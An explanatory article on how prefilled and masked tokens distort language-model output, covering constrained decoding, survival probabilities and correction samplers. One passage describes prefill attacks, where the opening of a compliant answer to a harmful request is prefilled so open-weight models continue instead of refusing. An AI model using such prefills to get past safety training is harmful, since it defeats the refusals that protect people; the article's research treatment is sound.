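# How forced or prefilled tokens distort what a language model generates next

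## What does it mean to force a model's tokens?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Normally the model generates every token of its answer. Forcing tokens means overriding some of those steps, either by writing part of the answer in advance or by ruling out certain tokens during generation. Developers do this mostly so that other software can read the result. Evaluators do it to make answers easy to score or to test a model's safety training, and attackers do it to try to break that training. The model still generates the rest of the answer, but it builds on text it might never have produced, so the rest can come out quite differently.

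### How a model generates text

At each step, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A sampler, which is ordinary code outside the model, draws one token from the distribution (or takes the most likely one) and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution from the extended text.

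The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and an output made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model answers an algebra question with "The answer is 14", and gives those four tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The probability of the whole output is their product, about 0.41. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so if the first token had been a curly brace, the model would have computed different probabilities for everything after it. The model does this calculation the same way whether a person typed the earlier tokens into the answer or the sampler drew them.

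Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with a list of further questions, since both occur in the training text. In the next stage, instruction training, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to adjust the model until it replies as an assistant, follows requests and declines harmful ones. The model still receives the conversation as one long text, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

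A refusal is therefore a sequence of tokens like any other. Training has made an opening such as "I'm sorry" very likely after a dangerous request, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. Some services add a safeguard outside this process. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Claude Opus 5.5 ships with safety classifiers that the service can use to decline a request.

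### Three ways to get an answer in JSON

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses an algebra question as an example: if 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x? The answer is 14. A program reading the answer needs it in JSON, a text format that puts named values inside curly braces, here `{"answer": "14"}`. Without steering, a model would probably reply in a sentence or work through the algebra first, and the program could not read that.

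The developer can prefill the reply by placing the text `{"answer": "` at the start of the model's turn. The model then continues as if it had written those characters itself. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against hostile prefills, defines prefilling as fixing the first k tokens of the response and letting the model generate freely from the next token on. It doesn't matter how likely the model was to write those k tokens. Nobody alters the model's next-token distribution after the prefill, so the model may not close the quotation marks and the brace.

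Masking, also called constrained decoding, instead limits which tokens the model can generate at every step. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines which complete strings are valid. In practice, the developer usually starts with a JSON schema, a list of fields and their types, which software converts into a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a parser reads the partial output and returns the tokens that may come next, and the decoder discards the others. It sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

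Suppose the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply are 0.7 for "The", 0.2 for "x", 0.06 for `{` and 0.04 for `{"`. Only the last two can begin a valid answer. Their probabilities sum to 0.1, so the decoder divides each by 0.1 and samples between them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The list of valid tokens changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema whose only field is called "value", where an opening brace is a valid first token but is no longer valid once the output reads `{"val`.

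At many positions the grammar allows only one token. The field in the algebra example has to be called "answer", so after the opening brace and quotation mark, masking raises the next token's probability to 1, however low the model had set it. At such positions masking does the same thing as a prefill. Unlike a prefill, the mask also constrains the value and everything after it, up to the final brace. It checks only the form, so it allows `{"answer": "27"}` even though 27 is wrong. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers what the decoder can emit and doesn't affect what the model prefers.

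The developer can also ask for JSON by adding "Reply in JSON with one field called answer" to the prompt. This adds text to the context but doesn't force any tokens. When it works, it makes the brace a more likely first token, but every other token remains possible. In OpenAI's 2024 test of complex schemas, a model trained to follow schemas complied 93% of the time without masking and 100% with it. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%.

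People often confuse asking for a format with masking, partly because products combine them. When a developer sends Claude a schema through the interface described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the service applies a mask and adds a system prompt explaining the expected format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) left masking alone out of its experiments because a mask with no mention of the format in the prompt produced incoherent output. A drop in accuracy "under structured output" can therefore come from the instruction, the mask or both. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and switch the mask on and off. Lee and colleagues did this and traced most of the loss in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to the instruction.

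### Where each one is in use

Masking suits any case where a model's output goes straight into other software. In tool calling, for example, the model writes a function's name and arguments, and the surrounding program runs the function. OpenAI shows a model turning a question about last May's late orders into a database query whose column names must come from a fixed list. OpenAI's earlier "JSON mode" made the model more likely to produce valid JSON but did not force it to follow a particular schema.

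Anthropic currently applies the grammar to the final answer but not to the reasoning that some models write before it. Both companies let a refusal override the schema. A related setting, forced tool choice, makes the model call a tool instead of replying in text. Anthropic no longer supports it on Claude Opus 5.5.

Prefills can serve some of the same purposes, and they also steer style. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide with examples for Claude 3.5, recommends prefilling a single `{` to get JSON without an introduction, and a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in character during role-play. Its sample request asks for Claude's favourite colour and prefills a reply that already picks green and stops at "because", so the model only has to supply reasons for a choice that someone else made.

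Anthropic has since removed prefill from its newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The company's *Prompting best practices* now recommends structured outputs or plain instructions instead, and lists getting around unnecessary refusals among prefill's former uses. In these models, developers can no longer prefill the last turn, the one the model is about to write, but they can still place their own assistant messages earlier in a conversation.

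Evaluators force tokens to score multiple-choice tests. A common method is to prefill "The answer is (" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, which amounts to a prefill followed by a mask that allows only four tokens. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 can hide how unlikely the model was to write any of the four letters. If the model gives B a probability of 0.03 and the other three letters 0.02 in total, B gets a rescaled score of 60%, although the model would have written something other than these four letters 95 times in 100.

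In safety tests, the prefill is usually the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tests a range of these openings on recent open-weight models, which can then continue the answer instead of refusing. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls its first output tokens, so removing prefill from a commercial interface does not protect these models.

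### Three meanings of "distort"

Researchers say that forced tokens "distort" a model's output, but they use the word for three different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The statistical claim is that masking generally samples from the wrong distribution. On this view, the right one is the target distribution, which is the distribution of the model's valid outputs when it writes freely. Masking removes tokens that are invalid now, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to finish with a valid output after each remaining token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that to match the target distribution, a decoder would have to weight each candidate token by that likelihood.

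The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the KL divergence. For distributions q and p over the same outcomes,

KL(q‖p) = the sum over outcomes i of q(i) × log(q(i) / p(i)),

which is zero when the two are identical. Take a first token with just two possible outcomes, and let the model give `{` a probability of 0.1 and "The" a probability of 0.9. Suppose that a format instruction raises the brace to 0.5. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9), or about 0.74 bits. A mask that leaves only the brace gives 1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The order of the two distributions matters. Measured the other way round, the divergence for the mask is infinite, because the model gave 0.9 to a token that has become impossible.

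For any mask, the sum reduces to log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gave to the valid tokens. Reddy and colleagues show that adding this quantity over the steps, and averaging over the outputs that masking produces, gives the divergence for whole outputs. But this divergence measures distance from the unrestricted model, not from the target distribution. If the model rarely satisfies a constraint by itself, the divergence will be large even for a decoder that samples from the target perfectly.

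Another complaint is that forcing puts the model off-distribution, in a context it would rarely or never reach by itself. Prefilling can do this without any statistical error. Sampling freely after a fixed opening gives the same distribution of outputs as having the model write many replies and keeping only those with that opening. But if the model would open that way only once in a million replies, its training may have had little influence on what comes next. Masking can also put the model in such a context by requiring punctuation and field names. In the algebra example, Reddy and colleagues found that the valid tokens always held less than 53% of the model's probability, and almost none at the start.

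The practical claim is that the model does worse at its task. With masking, the model in the algebra example answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. When it wrote an unmasked draft first, it put nearly all its probability on 14, the correct value of x. This example shows that a well-formed reply can contain the wrong number, but not how often that happens.

Format instructions can make a model do worse even without masking, as Lee and colleagues found. A mask can also change the distribution a lot without doing harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking an answer cannot lower the probability of the correct one, provided that the correct answer is itself valid and that the prompt, the expected format and any earlier reasoning stay the same. This is because masking divides the probability of the correct answer by the α of each step, and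 no α is greater than 1.

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues depends heavily on its conditions. It counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so "The answer is 14" would score nothing without the mask. It also holds the reasoning fixed. Nguyen and colleagues find that the mask can help or hurt when it restricts the reasoning too. The proof is compatible with the wrong answer of 27 because Reddy and colleagues compared a masked answer with one that followed an unconstrained draft, and the draft changes the reasoning.

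## Why does masking invalid tokens skew the output?

Masking removes the tokens that would make a valid output impossible and keeps the model's relative probabilities for the rest. Those probabilities skew the output because a token can be allowed and still lead to text that the model would almost never finish validly. Without masking, most attempts that begin with such a token end up invalid, so few valid outputs begin that way. Masking forces all of these attempts to end validly, which makes such outputs much too common.

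### The masking formula and the target distribution

Let y₁ … yₙ be a valid output for a prompt x, and let αₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. For each allowed token, masking gives

M(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / αₜ

and it gives every other token zero. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of the whole output, which can then stand next to the target distribution:

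Masking: M(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ … yₙ | x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Target: T(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ … yₙ | x) / Z

Z is the total probability that the model gives to all valid outputs. The target distribution divides the probability of every valid output by Z, so an output that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Masking instead divides by a number that varies from output to output. This number is smallest for outputs where the mask removed the most probability during generation, so their probabilities are scaled up the most.

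The proof by Nguyen and colleagues still holds, because it compares masking with the unmasked model. But masking can raise a valid output's probability by less than the target distribution would, and the correct answer may be such an output.

To sample from the target one token at a time, a decoder needs the target's next-token probabilities. Call the text so far s (prompt included) and a candidate token v. The probability that the model writes s, then v, and then finishes validly is

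P(s) × P(v | s) × h(sv),

where h(sv) is the survival probability of the extended text, the chance that the model, left to itself, would finish it validly. The probability that the model writes s and finishes validly in any way is P(s) × h(s). Dividing the first by the second gives

T(v | s) = P(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s).

Since h(s) is the same for every candidate, the exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the survival probability of the text it creates, then rescale. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem for grammars in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and called the extra factor "expected future grammaticality". *Attention Meets Reachability* identifies the formula as Doob's h-transform, a method from probability theory for conditioning a random process on a later event.

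Masking uses the same formula with cruder values of h. It sets h to 0 for a forbidden token, which is correct, and to 1 for every other token, however small that token's true survival probability is.

### A worked example with 17 valid strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small example from Park and colleagues. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The total probability of the valid strings, Z, is 17/32, so the target gives each of them a probability of (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

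A masked decoder instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other 16 valid strings at 1/32 each. Both digits are valid at the first position, so the mask changes nothing there and each comes up half the time. After a 0, the grammar allows only more 0s, so the mask raises the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1 at each of the remaining four positions. After a 1, every continuation is valid, so the mask leaves the probabilities of those 16 strings unchanged.

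The survival probabilities correct this at the first digit. After a 0, the model finishes validly only if it writes four more zeros, so the survival probability is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. After a 1, every continuation is valid, so the survival probability is 1.

| First digit | Model's probability | Survival probability | Product | Target (product ÷ 17/32) | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
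| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

No further correction is needed after the first digit. If that digit is 0, only one valid string remains, and if it is 1, every survival probability is 1.

The KL divergence from the target to the masked output, with natural logarithms, is

KL(T‖M) = 1/17 × ln((1/17) / (1/2)) + 16/17 × ln((1/17) / (1/32)) ≈ −0.126 + 0.595 ≈ 0.47 nats,

or about 0.68 bits.

### The skew in real models

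Park and colleagues tried the same grammar on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral. They prompted it to generate a binary string that ends with a 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without the mask, but only about 30% did with it.

The model started with 0 or 1 about equally often. Whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000, which does not satisfy the request. Park and colleagues illustrate the size of the error with round numbers. In their example, the model gives each further 0 a probability of 0.45 and stopping after the fifth 0 a probability of 10⁻⁸. The survival probability after the first 0 is then 0.45⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or about four in ten billion, but masking treats it as 1.

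That explains about half of the outputs. Roughly another 20 in 100 must have started with 1 and ended in 0, probably for the same reason, this time at the fifth digit. The grammar allows either digit there, but a model following the prompt would rarely stop after a 0, and masking doesn't account for that.

The tools developers use mask tokens this way. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) list the open-source libraries Outlines and XGrammar and the OpenAI API, and say they know of no correction for the skew in any of them.

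The skew also appears in ordinary JSON. For *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote schemas with so few valid strings that they could list them all. They recorded the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, at every point in every string. This let them calculate the masked distribution and the target exactly, without sampling.

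| Schema | Valid strings | Output | Target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | "error" | about 8% | 27% |
| Type and value | 4 | type "b" | 1.7% | 43.8% |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | flag true, code 000 | 1.0% | 12.1% |

In a fourth schema, for web requests, masking changed even the most likely path. The target distribution gave one path a probability of 55.4%, while masking gave a different path 62.6%. Across five schemas, the total variation distance between the two distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

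Software that acts on the status field would therefore receive "error" about three times as often as it appears in the model's own valid answers. The 8% may not reflect only how the model assesses the status, however. The grammar of Nie and colleagues accepts only one way of writing each JSON object, with no optional spaces, so a reply with an extra space counts as invalid. Some of the difference in survival probability may come from how the model formats the text after each word rather than from the status itself.

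Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The check guarantees that the output follows the large model's distribution, including any mask applied to it, so speculative decoding doesn't remove the skew. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and grammar, where the samples differed from the masked distribution by at most 0.007 in total variation.

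### Program synthesis and parsing

Park and colleagues also measured the skew on longer outputs, using Mistral-7B and 2,000 samples per task. In fifteen tasks, the model had to write a short program that manipulates strings, such as one that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F.". In another fifteen, it had to write a formula over four-bit numbers that satisfies a logical condition, and in six it had to give the grammatical structure of an English sentence.

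For each task, "Grammar-Aligned Decoding" compares an average based on the model's own probabilities for outputs sampled with masking to the value the target distribution would give, then sums the squared differences. It does the same for ASAp, the paper's own sampler, which uses its earlier samples to move closer to the target.

| Tasks | Masking, sum of squared gaps | ASAp, sum of squared gaps |
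|---|---|---|
| String programs (15) | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| Four-bit formulas (15) | 1.852 | 0.802 |
| Sentence parsing (6) | 0.109 | 0.159 |

With masking, the typical gap per task is almost 0.4 on the string programs and 0.35 on the formulas, which is large for averages that lie between 0 and 1. The six parsing tasks are too few to support a conclusion. Training the model further on formulas and parses did not remove the gap between masking and the target on the held-out problems that Park and colleagues tried.

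The effect on correctness is less clear. On one string task, masking produced 12 correct programs in 2,000 samples and ASAp produced 1,588. On another, masking produced 363 and ASAp 69. Masking did better on eight of the 13 string tasks that at least one sampler solved, while ASAp produced a geometric mean of 38% more correct samples on the formulas.

This comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, ASAp was still far from the target on some tasks after 2,000 samples, so its score there is not the target's score. Second, the target keeps the model's relative probabilities, which helps only if the model tends to give correct programs higher probability. In the task where masking won by 363 to 69, masking happened to favour the most likely output. These results show that masking can change which programs the model generates, sometimes drastically, but not that it usually makes them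 worse.

Özgü and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the target to masked output on 14 of these four-bit grammars, again with Mistral-7B. It ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and was below 0.1 for half of them. On four database queries in SQL, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. The skew therefore varies from almost none to about as much as in the 17-string example.

Their method can miss some of the distortion, though. They drew 1,000 unmasked samples, kept the valid ones, and compared the two distributions only on those outputs. If masking often produces a valid output that the model would almost never write by itself, as happened with Mixtral and 00000, that output will not be among the samples and the measured divergence will not include it.

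### When masking does no harm, and when it does most

At any given step, masking exactly matches the target if and only if all the allowed tokens have the same survival probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* and Nie and colleagues both prove this. The shared probability can be low. If every allowed token leaves the model a 10% chance of finishing validly, the factor of 0.1 cancels when the decoder rescales.

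A position with only one allowed token therefore adds no skew. In the 17-string example, the mask changes probabilities only at the last four zeros, but the error occurs at the first digit. Likewise, the brackets and field names in JSON can lower the survival probability of an earlier choice, but the skew arises at that choice.

Masking is also nearly exact when the model would almost always finish validly without a mask, because every survival probability is then close to 1. A format instruction in the prompt should therefore reduce the skew from masking.

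*Attention Meets Reachability* gives an upper limit on the skew at any one step. The KL divergence from the masked distribution to the target cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest survival probabilities. In the 17-string example that ratio is 16, so the limit is 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence in this direction is 0.75. A ratio close to 1 guarantees a small skew, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee a large one, since the token with a low survival probability may be one the model rarely picks.

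Masking skews the output most when the model gives a token high probability but is unlikely to follow it with a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* has a small example in which the only valid strings are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time, and its probability of then completing a valid string is 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". With masking, 40% of outputs are "ba". In the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on the string being valid, the share is 0.004 / 0.064, or about 6%.

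Small errors can also add up over a long output. Nie and colleagues worked through an example in which a model writes 30 digits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, and the grammar allows at most 15 ones. Masking gives the first digit a 0.70 probability of being a 1, compared with 0.48 under the target distribution. The masked decoder keeps writing ones too often until it reaches the limit, and then it has to fill the rest with zeros. Over whole strings, the total variation distance between the masked and target distributions reaches 0.91. Any rule that limits a count or a length could cause the same problem.

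Masking can even fail to produce a valid output. If the grammar allows nesting, a decoder can keep opening brackets indefinitely, because each one is a valid next token. Dang and colleagues tested JSON function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their masked sampler developed four candidate outputs in parallel and favoured the more promising ones, but only about 95% of its outputs were valid within the limit.

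The largest gap occurred in a case where the target is a poor standard. Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B generate balanced brackets, up to 16 characters long and three levels deep, and found a total variation distance above 0.99 between the masked output and the target. Without masking, the model had about a one in 70 million chance of writing a valid string. Almost all of that chance belonged to the empty string, so the target consists almost entirely of empty outputs. Someone who wanted brackets would surely prefer the skewed output. The target is a sensible goal when the model produces valid outputs reasonably often, but less so as they become rare.

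### Why decoders cannot compute the exact correction

The survival probability of a partial output is a sum over every way of finishing it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty of computing this sum with the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The exact value is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end that way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 free positions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such texts, and the model would have to process each one.

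In a simpler model, such as a Markov model, the next token depends only on the last few tokens. Two partial outputs that end in the same tokens and have reached the same point in the grammar therefore have the same survival probability, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. In a neural language model, the next token depends on all the preceding text, so two partial outputs at the same point in the grammar can have different survival probabilities because of a difference fifty tokens earlier.

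Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. They consider one of the simplest constraints, that the output must stop at an exact length. Any logical formula with m true-or-false variables can be turned into a model that first writes m random bits, one for each variable. The model then stops if those bits make the formula true, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops after m bits is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ.

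Anyone who could compute that probability exactly could count the solutions to any such formula. The problem is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which no efficient method is known. The artificial model is a worst case, but like a real language model, it is easy to run one token at a time. Prefilling doesn't cause this difficulty, because the model continues from the fixed opening.

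The grammar can also cause difficulty. Nie and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, even if the model gives each token a fixed probability regardless of context.

Exact correction is possible when there are few valid outputs. For the schema with 2,000 valid strings, Nie and colleagues had to evaluate 4,232 partial outputs, and multiplying by the survival probabilities reproduced the target to within rounding error. A schema with a free-text field has far too many valid outputs for this, so a decoder can only estimate the survival probabilities.

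## How can the skew from masking be corrected, and at what cost?

A decoder can correct the skew by estimating survival probabilities, or by sampling in a way that doesn't need them. Both approaches require extra computation, either for each output or in advance for each grammar.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method uses no mask. The model writes a complete output, a program checks it, and if it is invalid the model starts again. The outputs that pass follow the target distribution exactly, because discarding invalid outputs doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid ones.

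Rejection sampling takes 1/Z tries on average, where Z is the total probability of all valid outputs. In OpenAI's schema test, the model complied 93% of the time without masking, so rejection sampling would have needed about 1.08 tries per output. It needs many more when the model rarely satisfies the grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on writing test scripts for the database software SQLite, using a grammar that required certain commands. Only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs were valid, or one in 250.

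Long outputs make this worse. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) points out that if every token has a probability p of introducing an error, an output of d tokens takes 1/(1 − p)ᵈ tries on average to generate without an error. For 200 tokens, that is about 7 tries when p is 1% and more than 28,000 when p is 5%.

### ASAp

Rejection sampling makes no use of its failures, so it can produce the same invalid output many times. ASAp, the sampler by Park and colleagues, uses each sample to improve the next one:

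1. It starts with a survival estimate of 1 for every partial output, so the first sample is an ordinary masked one.
2. During generation, it records how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens at each step.
3. It then works backwards through the sample. The new estimate for each partial output is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate for the text it creates. Forbidden tokens count as 0 and unexplored ones as 1.
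4. For the next sample, it multiplies each token's probability by the new estimate and rescales.

In the 17-string example, masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. Suppose ASAp's first sample is 00000. After each of the first four zeros, the grammar forbids a 1 that has probability 1/2. Working backwards, ASAp estimates a survival probability of 1/2 after four zeros, 1/4 after three, 1/8 after two and 1/16 after one. These values are exact, so each later sample has the correct probability of starting with 0, which is 1/17.

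A real model chooses from many thousands of tokens at each step, and each sample explores only one path. Unexplored paths keep an estimate of 1, which is usually too high. When ASAp lowers the estimate for an explored path, probability moves to the unexplored ones, including some that the model would complete even less often. ASAp can therefore move away from the target before it converges, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that convergence may take thousands of samples to begin. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the target than masked samples.

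Melcer and colleagues describe a form of ASAp that restarts from the beginning whenever the model samples a forbidden token. Before each restart, it removes the probability of the failed text. The outputs it returns follow the target distribution exactly, but it may need many restarts. In one test, Mistral-7B had to write up to 200 tokens without a particular vowel. This form of ASAp averaged 321 model calls per token of output and often reached the limit of 2,000 calls with only a few tokens written.

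### Monte Carlo methods

Importance weighting generates several masked outputs and then draws one of them at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The formulas for masking and the target give an output's target probability as its masked probability times α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ / Z, where each α is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. Z is the same for every output, so the product of the α's can be the weight. In the 17-string example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string has a weight of 1. If five of ten masked samples are 00000, the weighted draw returns it with probability (5/16) / (5/16 + 5) = 1/17.

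Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. It extends several partial outputs in parallel, periodically copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights. The results of both methods approach the target distribution as the number of candidates grows. With few candidates, they can be far from it, because copying cannot produce an opening that none of the candidates had.

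In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tested importance weighting and sequential Monte Carlo with ten candidates on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using about ten times as much computation as one masked output. When the task was to find names of people, places and organisations, masking with the most likely allowed token chosen at each step scored 0.434 out of 1, importance weighting 0.511 and sequential Monte Carlo 0.578. But in translation from English into written sign-language notation, masking scored 0.339, importance weighting 0.302 and sequential Monte Carlo 0.236. These results are weak evidence about the skew itself, because the versions they tested also scored candidates on how well they reflected the input, and they did not measure the distance to the target.

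Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) revises a single output repeatedly. The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest with the mask on. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, P(new) × Q(old | new) / (P(old) × Q(new | old))),

where Q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The unknown Z appears in both target probabilities and cancels. If the model always rewrites from the beginning, the fraction simplifies to the new output's importance weight divided by the old one's. In the 17-string example, the sampler always accepts a change from 00000 to a string starting with 1, but accepts the reverse change only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 16% after two and 5.9% after ten, almost exactly 1/17.

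Every output is valid. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, if the cut sometimes falls at the beginning, the distance to the target never increases and shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. After ten steps, three versions of the method had 2.1 to 5.1 times lower KL divergence than masking, and the version that always starts over did best. The measured divergence includes an unknown constant, so these figures can be used to rank the methods but not to tell how much of the gap remains.

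### Backtracking

When the model samples a forbidden token, masking replaces only that token, while the restarting form of ASAp discards the whole text. Approximately aligned decoding (AprAD), the method of Melcer and colleagues, usually discards the token and some of the text before it.

AprAD adapts the acceptance check from speculative decoding, which ensures that the output follows the large model's distribution. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the check keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose p is higher than their q, with probability proportional to p − q.

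When AprAD samples a forbidden token, it removes the probability of the failed text, as ASAp does, and then applies this check to the text so far. It uses the probabilities before the removal as q and those after it as p. The two are usually almost identical, so AprAD keeps most of the text. The result is approximate because AprAD runs the check only after the model has sampled a forbidden token.

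In the missing-vowel test, AprAD needed 4.2 model calls per token. Human raters gave its texts an average of 4.52 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.56 for masking and 4.68 for unconstrained text. Masking often avoided the forbidden letter by misspelling words, such as "unches" for "inches".

Melcer and colleagues found a smaller benefit in programming, where the constraint ruled out calls to functions that don't exist. The model StarCoder2 15B solved 30.8% of problems on the first attempt with masking and 31.6% with either AprAD or ASAp. AprAD made 1.6% more model calls than unconstrained generation, and ASAp made 11% more.

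Backtracking helps most when the model's preferred answer is invalid and its next choice begins differently. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix with the PyTorch library. The model gave a 57% probability to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer supports, and 19% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. With masking, the most likely result was `matrix_power`, a different operation to which the unmasked model gave only 0.2%. The mask could remove "rank" only after the model had written `matrix_`, so the decoder had to finish with one of the remaining names that begin that way.

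AdapTrack uses the same survival estimates as ASAp but applies them to the output in progress. After `matrix_`, the model gives the forbidden "rank" a probability of 99.59%, which lowers the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that opening with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another. It makes this check after every new token, even if the model hasn't sampled an error. In the 17-string example, these checks give 00000 a probability of exactly 1/17 from the first output on. The general proof by Li and colleagues covers the relative probabilities of the outputs that AdapTrack explored during decoding.

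AdapTrack made about 20% more model calls than masking in one set of function-name tests and 60% more in another, where the model's usual names were mostly invalid. In the second set, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B named the correct function 55% of the time with AdapTrack, up from 18% with masking. On GitHub code that uses the same functions, the rate rose from 36% to 49%. Li and colleagues chose these functions because their names had changed between versions, so ordinary code should benefit less. On a general set of programming problems, the model's success rate rose from 64% to 69%.

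### Estimating survival probabilities in advance

SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, trains a small predictor once for each grammar. The language model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask, and the software labels every token by whether its output was valid. A logistic regression or a small neural network then learns to predict this label from the candidate token and the current position in the grammar. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction.

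The mask still guarantees a valid output, but the predicted survival probabilities can be wrong by any amount. SHIM gives the same estimate to any two partial outputs at the same point in the grammar, even if the language model would continue them differently. Dang and colleagues instead get estimates from a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that they train to imitate the language model. This makes survival probabilities easier to compute, but Özgü and colleagues note that imitating the full output distribution takes a lot of computation.

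Across the 14 grammars for four-bit formulas, the average KL divergence from the target was 0.165 with masking and between 0.035 and 0.038 with the two full versions of SHIM. The logistic regression took 2.5 seconds per output and masking took 3.0, probably because the logistic regression avoids choices that force long endings. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and had an average divergence of 0.351. Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples, well before it could converge, so its divergence would probably fall with more samples.

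The difference in running time was far greater on a full SQL grammar, where ASAp took about 84 minutes for one sample and SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. ASAp tracks every possible reading of the partial text separately, and its memory use grew by 7 to 8 megabytes with each token.

SHIM can also make the skew worse. The logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on three of four SQL queries. On the fourth, which combined data from several tables, its divergence was 0.375, compared with 0.251 for masking. SHIM also depends on the model writing some valid outputs by itself. At the success rate of the SQLite test scripts, only about four of the 1,000 training outputs would be valid.

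Survival estimates can also correct speculative decoding. Nie and colleagues prove that the output follows the target exactly if the decoder multiplies the large model's probability for each token by that token's true survival probability before checking the small model's drafts. If the small model drafts 0 or 1 with equal probability in the 17-string example, checking against the masked probabilities keeps every draft, while checking against the corrected ones keeps a drafted 0 with probability (1/17) / (1/2) = 2/17 and otherwise replaces it with a 1, so 0 comes first 1/17 of the time. On small JSON schemas with exact survival probabilities, the corrected decoder came within 0.0052 of the target in total variation distance while accepting about 95% of drafted tokens.

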